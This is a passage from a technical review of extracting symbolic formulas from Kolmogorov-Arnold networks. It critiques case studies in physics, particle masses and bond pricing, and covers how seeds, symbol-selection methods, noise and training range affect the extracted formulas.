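The third model is harder. Its boundary is $E+e^p-V\cosh p=0$, where $p$ sets how quickly electron hopping weakens with distance. A [4,2,1,1] network trained from scratch reached only about 75% accuracy. A [4,3,1,1] network reached 98.4%, and pruning it to [4,2,1,1] gave 97.7%. The smaller shape was therefore adequate, but training found a good solution only when it started from the larger one.

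Fully automatic symbol fitting produced a long formula with sines, arctangents, a hyperbolic tangent and an exponential. It was 97.1% accurate, 1.5 percentage points below the exact law. Alice then simplified by hand, making most of the curves lines or parabolas. Her formula was 96.6% accurate when she guessed a hyperbolic cosine for $p$, and shorter but 95.4% accurate when she used squares for $p$ as well.

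Neither version is the exact law. The one with the hyperbolic cosine includes 2,572.45 times the square of an expression in $V$ and $p$, and it cannot be simplified to $V\cosh p$. A hyperbolic cosine is also an odd guess for someone who has not seen the answer. Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but adjusting it did not produce the right formula.

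### Conserved quantities, motion and black holes

*KAN 2.0* applies its tools to several physical laws, all of them already known. One test looks for conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay constant while a system moves. Let $\mathbf z$ be the state of the system and $\mathbf f(\mathbf z)$ its rate of change. A quantity $H$ is conserved if

$$\mathbf f(\mathbf z)\cdot\nabla H(\mathbf z)=0$$

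for every state. For a weight on a spring with position $x$ and momentum $p$, in suitable units, the rate of change is $(p,-x)$. The energy $\tfrac12(x^2+p^2)$ has gradient $(x,p)$, and $px-xp=0$. The researchers used a KAN for $H$ and trained it to satisfy the equation at random points, so the equations of motion were an input and not something the network had to discover.

The test system was an oscillator that moves in two directions, and the network had two multiplication nodes. Runs with three random seeds gave three different conserved quantities: the energy in the $x$ direction, the energy in the $y$ direction and the angular momentum $xp_y-yp_x$. Each combines two products, which matches the network's two multiplication nodes. The quantity $xy+p_xp_y$ is also conserved and just as simple, but none of the runs produced it. Little is lost in this case, because a physicist could calculate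 its magnitude from the other three. On an unfamiliar system, though, a user would not know when to stop trying seeds.

Another test concerns the Lagrangian, a function that determines a system's equation of motion. In everyday mechanics it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The researchers trained a KAN to represent the Lagrangian by comparing the accelerations it implies with the true ones. Training can be unstable because the calculation divides by a second derivative that may be close to zero, so they started from a network that already contained the usual kinetic energy, $\tfrac12v^2$, where $v$ is the speed. For a pendulum, the speed part correctly stayed quadratic, as the researchers had set it, and the network learned the correct cosine for the position part.

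The second system was the very fast particle, moving in a uniform field, for which the researchers preferred $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ to the slightly better-fitting $(1-v^2)^{1/2}$. Their reasoning holds for kinetic energy, but the network was learning a Lagrangian, and in relativity the two differ. Under a constant force, a relativistic particle's acceleration is proportional to $(1-v^2)^{3/2}$. The speed part $K(v)$ of the Lagrangian must then satisfy

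$$K''(v)=(1-v^2)^{-3/2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad K(v)=-(1-v^2)^{1/2}$$

apart from terms that do not affect the motion. If the accelerations in the data followed ordinary relativity, the square root that the researchers rejected was the right answer, and their prior knowledge led them away from it. They would be right only if they had generated the data from a Lagrangian with the kinetic energy in it.

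A KAN did worse than an MLP on a problem about black holes. The space around a black hole has a symmetry that is not apparent in the standard description, and physicists took 17 years to find the change of time coordinate that reveals it. The researchers supplied everything except the time shift as a function of distance, so the network had to learn a function with one input and one output. The MLP reached a loss of $10^{-8}$, while the KAN stayed at $10^{-3}$ however fine its grid was.

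The KAN had learned one sign of the time shift on the left part of the range and the other on the right, with a break in between, because the shift works equally well with a plus or a minus sign. About one seed in three avoided this. The researchers then trained a KAN to copy the MLP's smooth solution and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which reduced the loss to $10^{-15}$. They did no symbol fitting, because a KAN with one input and one output is just a spline.

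In the tests on a rubber-like material, the researchers' hints helped with one stress component and hurt with another. They write that prior knowledge "skews the process" and that the rediscovered formulas are not the main point. They want to show that users can test their guesses easily, and the examples support that more modest claim.

### When electrons form a fractional Chern insulator

A fractional Chern insulator is a state of matter in which electrons in a crystal act collectively, much as they do in a strong magnetic field, but without one. Checking whether a crystal model has this state requires a quantum calculation that takes a lot of computing, so physicists use two quantities that are easier to compute as a guide. The trace violation $T$ and the Berry curvature fluctuation $\sigma_B$ both measure how far the electrons' energy band differs from the ideal case in a magnetic field,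 where both are zero. Physicists usually take smaller values as a better sign of the state.

In *Refining Heuristic Predictors of Fractional Chern Insulators using Machine Learning*, Mayné i Comas, Grossi Fonseca and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on simulated electrons in checkerboard and kagome lattices. For each set of model parameters, they ran the full calculation and computed a score $Q$, which is negative when the state is present and lower when the state is more stable. They trained KANs on 100,000 examples to predict $Q$ from $T$, $\sigma_B$ and the energy gap between bands. They had set up the simulation so that the gap could not affect $Q$, and the KANs correctly dropped it.

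People shaped the rest of the pipeline. The researchers tried eight network shapes and three penalty settings, and chose the best networks by accuracy and size. After several rounds of testing, they settled on a library of $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$, $1/x$, $e^x$ and zero. Every function with an $R^2$ above 0.95 on an edge stayed in the running, and the software tried all the combinations. This is more careful than taking the best match on each edge, because it judges the whole formula. The researchers then picked one formula for each lattice, weighing performance against simplicity:

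$$Q_{\text{checkerboard}}=-0.461+0.765\,T+\frac{1}{0.454\,\sigma_B+2.010}$$

$$Q_{\text{kagome}}=0.112-0.175\,e^{-4.109T}-0.311\,e^{-1.542\sigma_B}$$

The sign of $Q$ correctly indicated whether the state was present more than 80% of the time for the checkerboard lattice and more than 90% for kagome. Both datasets had roughly equal numbers of examples with and without the state, so guessing would score about 50%. Cutting the kagome training set to about 100 examples hardly changed performance, which is useful when examples are hard to produce.

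For kagome, the formula agrees with the usual rule. For checkerboard, contrary to the rule, a larger $\sigma_B$ lowers $Q$ and makes the state more stable. The effect is weak. At $\sigma_B=1$, a small change in $T$ matters about ten times as much as an equal change in $\sigma_B$. Two other checkerboard formulas of similar accuracy (83.2% and 81.8%) use different functions but show the same trend, so the trend is better supported than any one of the formulas.

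The finding also agrees with earlier theoretical work, which argued that a small $\sigma_B$ can be irrelevant or even harmful. The study therefore refines a known rule, and is probably the most useful result among these cases. One reason for caution is that $T$ and $\sigma_B$ tend to rise and fall together, as Mayné i Comas and colleagues point out. When two inputs are closely related, a fit can easily give one the wrong sign to compensate for a slightly wrong curve on the other.

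The checkerboard formula also fails for the ideal band in a magnetic field, where physicists understand this kind of state best. With $T=0$ and $\sigma_B=0$, it gives $Q=-0.461+0.498=0.037$, just on the wrong side of zero. The researchers sampled parameters around a point known to have the state, so the formula summarises that region and should not be used as a general law.

Both chosen formulas add a function of $T$ to a function of $\sigma_B$. Statisticians have fitted sums like these for decades, and a linear classifier might separate the two groups almost as well. Mayné i Comas and colleagues compare their formulas with the KANs they came from, but not with another kind of model.

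### The masses of the proton's relatives

With $I$ for isospin and $Y$ for hypercharge, the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula for a particle's mass is

$$M=aY+b\left[I(I+1)-\tfrac14Y^2\right]+c$$

The proton's family has four masses: 939, 1116, 1193 and 1318 MeV. In *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, the researchers copied each mass 1,000 times to stabilise training, which adds no information, as they acknowledge. After eight rounds of training and pruning, the KAN gave

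$$M=355.79(0.39-I)^2+142.62(1-0.66Y)^2+918.76$$

This does not look like the target, so they rearranged it by hand. Within this family, $\tfrac14Y^2=I-I^2$ for every particle, a relation that they had extracted with another KAN. It allows terms in $I$ to be exchanged for terms in $Y^2$ until $I(I+1)$ appears:

$$M=-188.26\,Y+39.14\,I(I+1)-17.03\,Y^2+1115.50$$

In the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, the coefficient of $Y^2$ must be minus a quarter of the coefficient of $I(I+1)$, which would make it −9.8 here instead of −17.03. The extracted formula has the right terms, but it leaves this coefficient free when the theory fixes it.

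The extra freedom also explains its typical error of 1.10 MeV, against 3.18 MeV for a least-squares fit of the true three-constant form. But four free constants can match these four masses exactly:

$$M=-189.5\,Y+38.5\,I(I+1)-16.375\,Y^2+1116$$

An error of 1.10 MeV is therefore worse than a pencil-and-paper solution with the same number of constants.

The comparison with PySR also needs revising. PySR found $M=80I^2-189.5Y+1111.5$ after rounding, and the researchers judged that this did not have the Gell-Mann–Okubo form. The relation they used to rearrange their own formula gives

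$$40\left[I(I+1)-\tfrac14Y^2\right]=40\left[I^2+I-I+I^2\right]=80I^2$$

So PySR had found exactly the least-squares version of the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, which is why both have an error of 3.18 MeV. The KAN's formula had benefited from hand algebra, but PySR's had not. When both are treated the same way, PySR recovers the known formula for this family and the KAN recovers a looser version of it.

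The match with theory depended even more on rearrangement for a second family of four heavier particles. Their isospin and hypercharge are related by $Y=2I-2$, so the coefficient of $I(I+1)$ can take any value as long as the other coefficients compensate. The researchers raised it from 20.66 to 348.03 by adding and subtracting the same quantity. This brought the ratio of the $Y^2$ coefficient to the $I(I+1)$ coefficient to −0.26, close to the theoretical −0.25. Any large coefficient would have given a ratio near −0.25, and a larger one would have come closer still, so the resemblance is not evidence about the particles.

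In a better test, the KAN fitted a straight line in $Y$ to noisy versions of the three lighter masses, leaving out the heaviest member, the omega particle. It predicted an omega mass of 1,679 MeV, slightly closer to the measured 1,672 MeV than the 1,684 MeV predicted by a least-squares line through the three unperturbed masses. Both predictions are good because the masses are nearly equally spaced, which physicists have known since the 1960s.

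The study also reports that when the data are noisy, the KAN's values for the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ vary less than those from least squares. The researchers added random errors of 5 MeV to the masses and fitted the same fixed formula 50 times with the KAN and 500 times with least squares.

With the form fixed, the formula is linear in $a$, $b$ and $c$. If the errors in the masses are independent, equally large and normally distributed, no unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can estimate these coefficients with a smaller spread than least squares. The least-squares estimate of $a$ is half the difference between the lightest and heaviest masses, $\tfrac12(939-1318)=-189.5$ MeV. Errors of 5 MeV in each mass give this estimate a spread of $5/\sqrt2=3.5$ MeV. The corresponding least-squares spreads are 3.3 MeV for $b$ and 3.5 MeV for $c$.

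If the KAN's estimates have a smaller spread on the same data, they must be biased. For example, a method that always returned −189.5, whatever the data, would have no spread. The researchers attribute the stability of the KAN's estimates partly to regularisation, a penalty during training, and such penalties usually pull constants towards zero. Stopping training early would keep them closer to their starting values.

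Statisticians often accept a small bias on purpose when it reduces the spread by more. But the study describes the KAN's estimates as both sharper and less biased, and in this test least squares has no bias to improve on. The comparison would have been more informative if it had reported the average squared distance from the noise-free values and included least squares with a similar penalty. The two methods may also have been fitted to different data. If each of the 1,000 copies of a mass had its own random error, averaging would cut the spread by a factor of about 32, but least squares would benefit just as much from the same copies.

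The result is a partial rediscovery. The target formula guided the algebra from start to finish, even though, according to the abstract, the KAN works "without imposing theoretical priors".

### The price of a catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond pays investors well unless disaster losses exceed a set threshold, in which case they lose some or all of their money. Pricing one usually requires simulating thousands of possible scenarios. Seow looked for a formula to replace the simulation, using 100,000 prices from a standard model of disasters and interest rates, not from the market.

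Seow first calculated an approximate price from a known formula that assumes total losses are lognormally distributed. The KAN learned only the logarithm of the ratio between the simulated price and this baseline. The library contained $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$, the exponential and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution. Seow chose $\Phi$ because it already appears in the baseline, and left out sines and hyperbolic tangents because they have no clear financial meaning.

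Seow tried 100 settings and extracted formulas from the ten best networks. Before symbol fitting, these networks explained about 75% to 78% of the variation in the correction on validation data. Afterwards, the best formula explained 59%, and three of the ten explained about 1% or less. The networks were too similar in accuracy for it to predict which formulas would fail.

The final formula is a straight-line term in the five inputs plus one term in $\Phi$. On 90,000 prices that had played no part in its development, the errors were:

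| Model | Average error in price |
|---|---|
| Extracted formula | 0.483% |
| KAN before symbol fitting | 0.403% |
| MLP | 0.378% |

The price error is below half a percent, but the baseline may account for most of that accuracy. On the test set, the final formula explained only 4.2% of the variation in the correction it was meant to predict. Seow replies, correctly, that the correction is small, so even a poor estimate of it gives an accurate price. For the same reason, the price error is a weak test of the formula. The results do not include the baseline alone, which would have shown how much the KAN added.

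For most bonds, the $\Phi$ term barely varies, and the formula is a nearly constant adjustment with a slight slope. For a bond with average inputs, the value inside $\Phi$ is 9.2, where $\Phi$ is practically 1 and hardly changes. The term starts to matter when that value falls below about 3, which requires an unusual combination of inputs, such as a low threshold, few coupons and a long time to maturity.

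Seow also checked that the price falls when interest rates or the frequency of disasters rise, and increases with the threshold, as it should. The formula does not guarantee this, but plots showed the right direction in all three cases. The KAN before symbol fitting had small wiggles, so the simpler formula has an advantage here. But the interest-rate check used a threshold of 5 billion dollars, while the training data ran from 7 to 13 billion. At low thresholds outside that range, the formula also gave some prices above the bond's face value.

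The extracted formula is new, but it only corrects a known approximation to a model whose rules Seow already knew. Its price error is larger than the MLP's.

### What a control would add

None of these studies found a previously unknown law. For each, a fairly simple comparison would help separate the KAN's contribution from what people or older methods could have supplied.

| Case | Type of result | Useful comparison |
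|---|---|---|
| Knot signature | Rediscovery | Another symbolic method, also told to look for a fraction |
| Localization | Partial rediscovery | A standard classifier using squares and products of the inputs |
| Laws in *KAN 2.0* | Mostly rediscovery | Another method given the same hints |
| Chern insulators | Refinement | A straight-line classifier on $T$ and $\sigma_B$ |
| Particle masses | Partial rediscovery | Least squares with the same number of constants |
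| Catastrophe bonds | Refinement | The baseline with a constant correction |

The comparisons researchers did make were often the most informative part of the study. The black-hole test would have looked difficult if the MLP had not solved it. In the rubber example, the researchers had to train another network without their approximate law to learn that the law was a hindrance.

Without a control, a case study can still show that a result is possible. Someone who follows the same steps with the same hints has a reasonable chance of getting a similar formula, and the formula's accuracy on new data does not depend on how it was found. But a single success does not show how many attempts failed, or whether a person with the same hints could have found the formula without a KAN. Researchers who already know the answer also know when to stop simplifying. Alice can reject a formula that is 97.1%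 accurate because the exact law is known, but a physicist studying a new material might well publish it.

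## How extracted formulas change with seeds, settings and data range

Most of the case studies present one formula from one chosen network. If a different random seed or a slightly stronger penalty produces a formula that is not equivalent to the first, at least one of the two is wrong, and how well they fit the data may not show which. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, by Francesco Sovrano and colleagues, attributes much of this instability to fitting each edge separately. Several symbols often fit one curve almost equally well, and a wrong symbol on one edge introduces errors into the calculations that follow it.

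### Several symbols for one curve

Suppose an edge has learned $\sin x$ from inputs between −1 and 1. Over that range, the polynomial $x-x^3/6$ stays within about 0.008 of the sine. The expression $1.306\tanh(0.77x)$ stays within 0.004 and needs only one function from the library. The three functions diverge outside that range.

| $x$ | $\sin x$ | $x-x^3/6$ | $1.306\tanh(0.77x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
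| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 1.191 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 | 1.281 |

Between −1 and 1, a tanh expression can match a sine with an $R^2$ above 0.99999, about as high as the correct functions scored in *Hello, KAN!*. Small flaws in the learned curve can therefore determine which function is selected, and those flaws change with the seed, the grid and the length of training. The search for constants also adds variation because it can settle on a poor frequency for a sine, making the correct function fit badly.

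The extracted formulas here are different functions, and only a wider range of inputs or much more precise data could distinguish them. Identifiability theory deals with a different ambiguity, in which several sets of curves compute exactly the same function.

An error on one edge can also grow later in the network. If the next curve is $e^{10h}$, an error of 0.008 in $h$ changes the output by about 8%. Retraining then moves the exponential's constants away from their correct values to compensate for the wrong symbol before it. Any edge that is still a spline can also bend to compensate, and its new shape may no longer match the correct function.

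### Ten equations under different settings

Sovrano and colleagues measured the effect on ten equations from the Feynman collection, with up to 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points for each. Their library has 25 functions, including powers up to $x^5$, inverse powers, roots, trigonometric functions and their inverses, and a Gaussian. The library in *Hello, KAN!* has ten, so theirs contains many more functions with similar shapes.

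Each network had one hidden layer with two multiplication nodes and a variable number of addition nodes. The researchers first trained it without a penalty, then ran several cycles of pruning and penalised training. They trained it once more without the penalty, chose symbols, and finished with a short round of training. They pruned nodes at a threshold of 0.1, ten times pykan's default.

| Setting | Values tried | Reference value |
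|---|---|---|
| Addition nodes | 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 5 |
| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pruning cycles | 1, 3, 5 | 3 |
| Random seed | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

They changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their reference values. This keeps the number of runs manageable, but it would miss a failure that occurs only with a combination of settings, such as a wide network and a weak penalty. They report the results for different seeds separately. Varying the other three settings gives 12 results per method for each equation, counting the reference network three times.

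### Trying each symbol inside the whole network

The first remedy in the study is greedy selection, which judges a symbol by the error of the whole network instead of its fit to one curve. It starts from the trained and pruned network and repeats these steps:

1. Find the most important edge that is still a spline.
2. Save the network, put one candidate symbol on that edge, and train the whole network for 100 steps.
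3. Record the error on validation data, then restore the saved network.
4. After trying every candidate, keep the symbol that gave the lowest error and move to the next edge.

A symbol that matches its curve well but causes problems further on now scores poorly. Later choices also depend on earlier ones, because the earlier symbols are already in the network.

Training 25 candidates for 100 steps each takes 2,500 steps per edge, while the whole network needed only 1,000 steps to train at the reference setting. The researchers say that trying every candidate often takes an unacceptable amount of computation in practice.

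Greedy selection also leaves similar functions hard to tell apart. For the study's running example, $\sin x_1+x_2^2$, with $x_1$ between −1 and 1, replacing the sine with the tanh expression leaves a mean squared error of about one millionth. The sine fits better only if its constants are very accurate, and 100 steps may not be enough to reach that accuracy. Testing a symbol inside the network also does not show how well it fits inputs outside the data.

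The second remedy, gated selection, makes the choice during training, as do several other methods. Each edge starts as a weighted mixture of all 25 functions:

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{25}\pi_k\big[\alpha_k\,g_k(\beta_kx+\gamma_k)+\delta_k\big]$$

Here $g_k$ is the $k$-th function in the library, and $\alpha_k$, $\beta_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\delta_k$ are its scale and shift constants. The weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights together with the constants, so a function gains weight if it helps the whole network. An entropy penalty, like the one on edges in the standard procedure, pushes each mixture towards a single function. Because functions such as $1/x^3$ can produce very large values, the method compresses large outputs before adding them up.

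As training continues, the software cuts each edge's list to ten functions and then to five. At the end it keeps the function with the largest weight. In the reported experiments, greedy selection then rechecked the last five functions. This takes 500 steps per edge instead of 2,500.

### What the remedies achieved

Sovrano and colleagues tested five methods. They tried edge-by-edge fitting and greedy selection on both ordinary spline KANs and FastKAN, a variant that replaces the spline's bumps with Gaussian ones, and they also tried gated selection. The table gives each method's median squared error on test data as the width, penalty and number of pruning cycles varied. A dash means the statistical comparison had no usable results.

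| Equation | Spline, edge-by-edge | Spline, greedy | FastKAN, edge-by-edge | FastKAN, greedy | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | 0.00105 | 0.000337 | – |
| I.10.7 | 0.0736 | 0.00238 | 0.0452 | 0.00134 | 0.0106 |
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 0.0331 | 1.03 | 0.0212 | 0.123 |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000141 | 0.000327 | 0.000147 | 0.000254 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 0.643 | 9.59 | 1.02 | – |
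| I.34.1 | 0.0188 | 0.00272 | 0.0857 | 0.00209 | 0.0596 |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00237 | 0.00223 | 0.00239 | – |
| II.6.15b | 0.000222 | 0.000216 | 0.000067 | 0.000168 | 0.000776 |
| II.21.32 | 0.00113 | 0.0000325 | 0.000048 | 0.000066 | – |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.000672 | 0.0000305 | 0.000487 | 0.00572 |

The largest gain is on I.12.1, where the median error fell 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212. Both the type of curve and the method of choosing symbols changed in that comparison, but most of the gain came from greedy selection, which alone brought the error down to 0.0331 with the spline network.

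Equation I.12.1 is the law of friction, a product of two variables. Both range from 1 to 5 in the Feynman data, so the product has a variance of about 26. An error of 9.49 is more than a third of that variance, so edge-by-edge fitting typically did badly on one of the simplest formulas in the collection, even though the network had multiplication nodes.

On II.6.15a, the best method was edge-by-edge fitting on FastKAN. Its error was only 13.6% below that of edge-by-edge fitting on splines, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On II.34.29a, greedy selection tripled the spline network's error.

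Greedy selection lowered the median error on nine of the ten equations with splines and on six with FastKAN, though some of those gains are negligible. The main evidence for it is that the best greedy version beat spline edge-by-edge fitting by a statistically significant margin on six equations.

Gated selection was less reliable. It beat edge-by-edge fitting on splines for three equations, lost on three, and gave no usable results on the other four. The researchers suspect that pruning removed good functions before the weights had settled. They suggest training longer before pruning or pruning more gently, but did not test either change.

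Changing only the seed can change the error greatly. On I.13.4, across three seeds at the reference setting, edge-by-edge fitting on splines had a mean error of 1,310 with a standard deviation of 2,210. Greedy selection had a mean error of 0.735 with a standard deviation of 0.394.

A low median error can hide such failures. On II.6.15a, FastKAN with edge-by-edge fitting had the lowest median error, but its mean error over the three seeds was 4.51, with a standard deviation of 7.81. One seed must therefore have had an error of about 13.5, while the other two had errors close to zero.

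### Stable errors and stable formulas

These results concern prediction error. Sovrano and colleagues also describe the formulas from greedy selection as more consistent, but they compared formulas only by inspection, without counting exact recoveries or scoring how similar the formulas from different runs were. For future work they propose measures such as the overlap between the functions used, or the number of edits needed to turn one formula into another.

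The errors suggest that exact recovery was not routine. The Feynman data are noise-free, so on I.12.1 the correct product with well-trained constants would have an error near zero. The best median error was 0.0212, so the typical formula either had the wrong form or had constants that needed more training.

The researchers also weakened the baseline, edge-by-edge fitting, by switching off pykan's option to prefer the simpler function when two fit about equally well. They argue that this option relies on hand-assigned complexity scores, which can decide between close fits for reasons unrelated to accuracy and can differ for equivalent expressions. Switching it off is a fair way to isolate the effect of testing symbols inside the network. But the option could also have prevented some wrong choices, such as a Gaussian in place of a square (near its peak, a bell curve is almost a parabola), so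 greedy selection's advantage over a normally configured baseline may be smaller. Greedy selection also used far more computing, and the study did not give the baseline an equal amount.

Some of the variation arises in training, before any symbols are chosen, and a better way of choosing symbols cannot fix a network that has not learned the function. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) trained a KAN with 468 different seeds and an MLP with roughly 300. Some of the KANs had very large errors, while the MLP's performance changed little from seed to seed.

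### Noise in the data

Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Functions with Noise*, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 3,000 training points. The test error rose from 0.0013 to 0.032 for $xy$, and from 0.0042 to 0.034 for a four-variable function with two sines inside an exponential.

Those increases are large, but any flexible model would show similar ones. A least-squares fit of $p$ constants to $n$ points with noise $\sigma$ has a typical error of about $\sigma\sqrt{p/n}$. A [4,2,1,1] network with five grid intervals has 11 edges with 8 spline coefficients each, so $p=88$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $n=3000$, the typical error is $0.2\times\sqrt{88/3000}=0.034$, which matches the error Shen and colleagues measured for the four-variable function. They did not train MLPs for comparison, so their results are not evidence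 that KANs are unusually sensitive to noise.

The rule also predicts that 25 times as much data will divide the error by five. In the tests, the error fell by a factor of 4.3 to 6.3. Smoothing the data before training helped only when the noise was very strong, and combining smoothing with more data worked worse than using more data alone.

This is a good reason to extract a formula from noisy data. A formula with nine constants, like the one for $xy$ in the MATLAB replication, would have an expected error of only 0.011 under the same conditions if its form is correct. But the right form is hard to find. Shen and colleagues found that a [4,4,2,1] network fitted the four-variable function more accurately than the ideal [4,2,1,1] shape, whose error sometimes rose with more data or less noise. They warn that training on noisy data without prior knowledge of the function may give inconsistent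 results.

Sharp features are harder to learn than smooth ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN versus MLP on Irregular or Noisy Functions*, compared KANs and MLPs with similar numbers of parameters on functions of one variable. KANs did better on $x^2$ and $e^x$, while MLPs eventually did better on $|x|$, on $1-\sqrt{|x|}$ and on functions with jumps. A cubic spline rounds off the corner in $|x|$, so the absolute value function can seem to fit the learned curve poorly even when it is in the library.

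Noise hid these corners and jumps almost completely. With more data, the networks could recover some of the corners but still missed the jumps. Zeng and colleagues are inconsistent about which network copes better with noise. For smooth functions, they report at one point that KANs do worse when the noise is strong, but conclude elsewhere that KANs do better with noise. Their statements about noisy functions that grow without limit also conflict.

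In *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Kumar (2026) fitted 15 types of model to 50 equations, with 500 training points for each. The table shows the median test error divided by the standard deviation of the target, so a value of 1 is about as bad as always predicting the average. Noise levels are also given as multiples of that standard deviation.

| Noise | Spline KAN | KAN with tanh edges | MLP |
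|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.118 | 0.166 |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.178 | 0.258 |
| 1.0 | 0.743 | 0.324 | 0.492 |

Of the 15 models, the spline KAN performed best on clean data and worst at the highest noise level. A KAN whose edges are all scaled and shifted tanh curves is not flexible enough to fit the noise, and it began to outperform the spline KAN somewhere between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.3.

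Tuning the penalty can remove much of this weakness. On 18 of the equations, Kumar chose the penalty strength by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-back parts of the training data. At the highest noise level, this cut the spline KAN's error from 0.784 to 0.329, about the same as the error with tanh edges. On clean data, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.040. The main problem is therefore too much freedom in the curves, not the KAN layout.

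Kumar tested trained networks, not formulas. The best evidence on formulas comes from tests of KAN-SR, the program that combines single-layer KANs with a brute-force search. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez measured how often it recovered the exact equation as they added noise to the output. A noise level of 0.1 means the random errors are a tenth of the output's typical size.

| Noise | Easy | Medium | Hard |
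|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 60% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 45% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 45% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 25% | 4% |

The sets contain 30, 40 and 50 equations, so the program recovered 58 of the 120 without noise and 28 at the highest noise level. It lost 12 of those 30 equations at the lowest noise level, which would hardly affect predictions. With ten times as much noise, it lost only one more. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez call the program robust to noise, but they did not run the competing programs on noisy data.

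Irrelevant inputs did much less damage. When the data included variables that were not in the equation, KAN-SR still recovered 86.7% of the easy equations, while PySR's recovery rate fell from 60% to 20%.

### Outside the training range

A short way past the end of the grid, all of a spline's basis functions are zero and only the SiLU term remains, whatever the curve's shape inside the grid. Replacing the curve with a named function defines how it continues beyond the grid, which is one of the main reasons to extract a formula, but the accuracy of that continuation depends on which function is chosen.

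Kumar trained networks on the middle 60% of each input's range and tested them above it. The spline KAN's median error was 0.582, about 30 times its error in the main test on clean data, where training and test points shared a range. The KAN with tanh edges had an error of 1.031, slightly worse than predicting the average. Tanh edges resist noise well but level off where many of the true functions keep growing. Kumar's new design, which adds a power of the input to each tanh edge, had the lowest median error, 0.416, but its advantage over the spline KAN was not statistically clear in an equation-by-equation comparison.

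*seqKAN* (2025), a study of KANs for sequences, found that its new network outperformed the comparison systems by a wider margin when a hidden variable left its training range. This result concerns the network, not a formula extracted from it. The researchers describe extracting formulas from KANs as "painstaking".

In *Symbolic-KAN* (2026), a network that selected named functions during training followed the correct quadratic trend into a region without data. On a more complicated target, the same method selected a sine, a cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$, which together only approximated the true expression. Such an approximation gives no reason to expect accurate predictions outside the training data.

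A fermentation example from Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez shows how a narrow range can hide part of a law. They simulated 12 batches of microbes growing on a nutrient and added 2% noise. The true growth rate, with $X$ for the concentration of microbes and $S$ for that of the nutrient, is

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{30.87\,XS}{(X+121.87)(S+105.4)}$$

and KAN-SR extracted

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\frac{0.25\,XS}{S+103.51}$$

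The extracted formula predicted new batches well, but it lacks the factor $X+121.87$, which slows growth as the microbes become crowded. Crowding had little effect in the simulated batches. They started with at most 0.4 units of microbes and 90 of nutrient, and each unit of nutrient produces 0.07 units of microbes, so $X$ could never exceed about 6.7. At that level, crowding slows growth by only about 5%.

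The new batches had the same range of starting conditions, so they could not expose the missing factor. At $X=50$, the extracted formula would overestimate growth by about 40%. A researcher who did not know the true law could discover this error only by running a batch with far more microbes.

The program also extracted formulas for the nutrient and for the product that the microbes make. The true equations for all three contain the same constant, 105.4, but the extracted values were 103.51, 118.76 and 129.51. Even without new data, a biologist who expected a single growth process to drive all three would have reason to doubt the formulas, however well they predicted.

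## Methods that build sparsity and symbols into training

The standard procedure prunes and fits symbols only after training, so nothing in the training loss favours curves that match the operator library. Several researchers instead remove edges, choose functions, or do both during training. Another group still prunes after training but scores the nodes differently.

### Training an on/off switch

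A penalty on the size of curves makes them small but rarely exactly zero, so the standard procedure needs a threshold. A more direct penalty would count the edges in use, which is called the ℓ0 norm. Gradient descent cannot reduce this count directly, because the count stays the same as a curve shrinks and drops only when the curve reaches zero.

Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma published a way round this in 2018, and Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, applied it to KANs. They multiply each edge function by a gate $z$, which is 0 when the edge is off and 1 when it is on. During training the gate is partly random. The software draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

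$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u-\ln(1-u)+\alpha}{\tau}\right),\qquad z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid, $\alpha$ is a number that training can adjust, and $\tau$ is a fixed temperature, typically 2/3. The second formula stretches $s$ a little beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cuts off the excess, so that $z$ can be exactly 0 or exactly 1.

With $\alpha=0$, drawing $u=0.1$ gives $z=0$, $u=0.5$ gives $z=0.5$, and $u=0.9$ gives $z=1$. Over many draws, the gate is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17%, and partly open otherwise. The partly open draws make training possible because a slightly larger $\alpha$ then opens the gate slightly more, and the software can calculate how much this would change the prediction error. $\alpha$ tends to rise if the edge is useful; otherwise, the penalty pushes it down.

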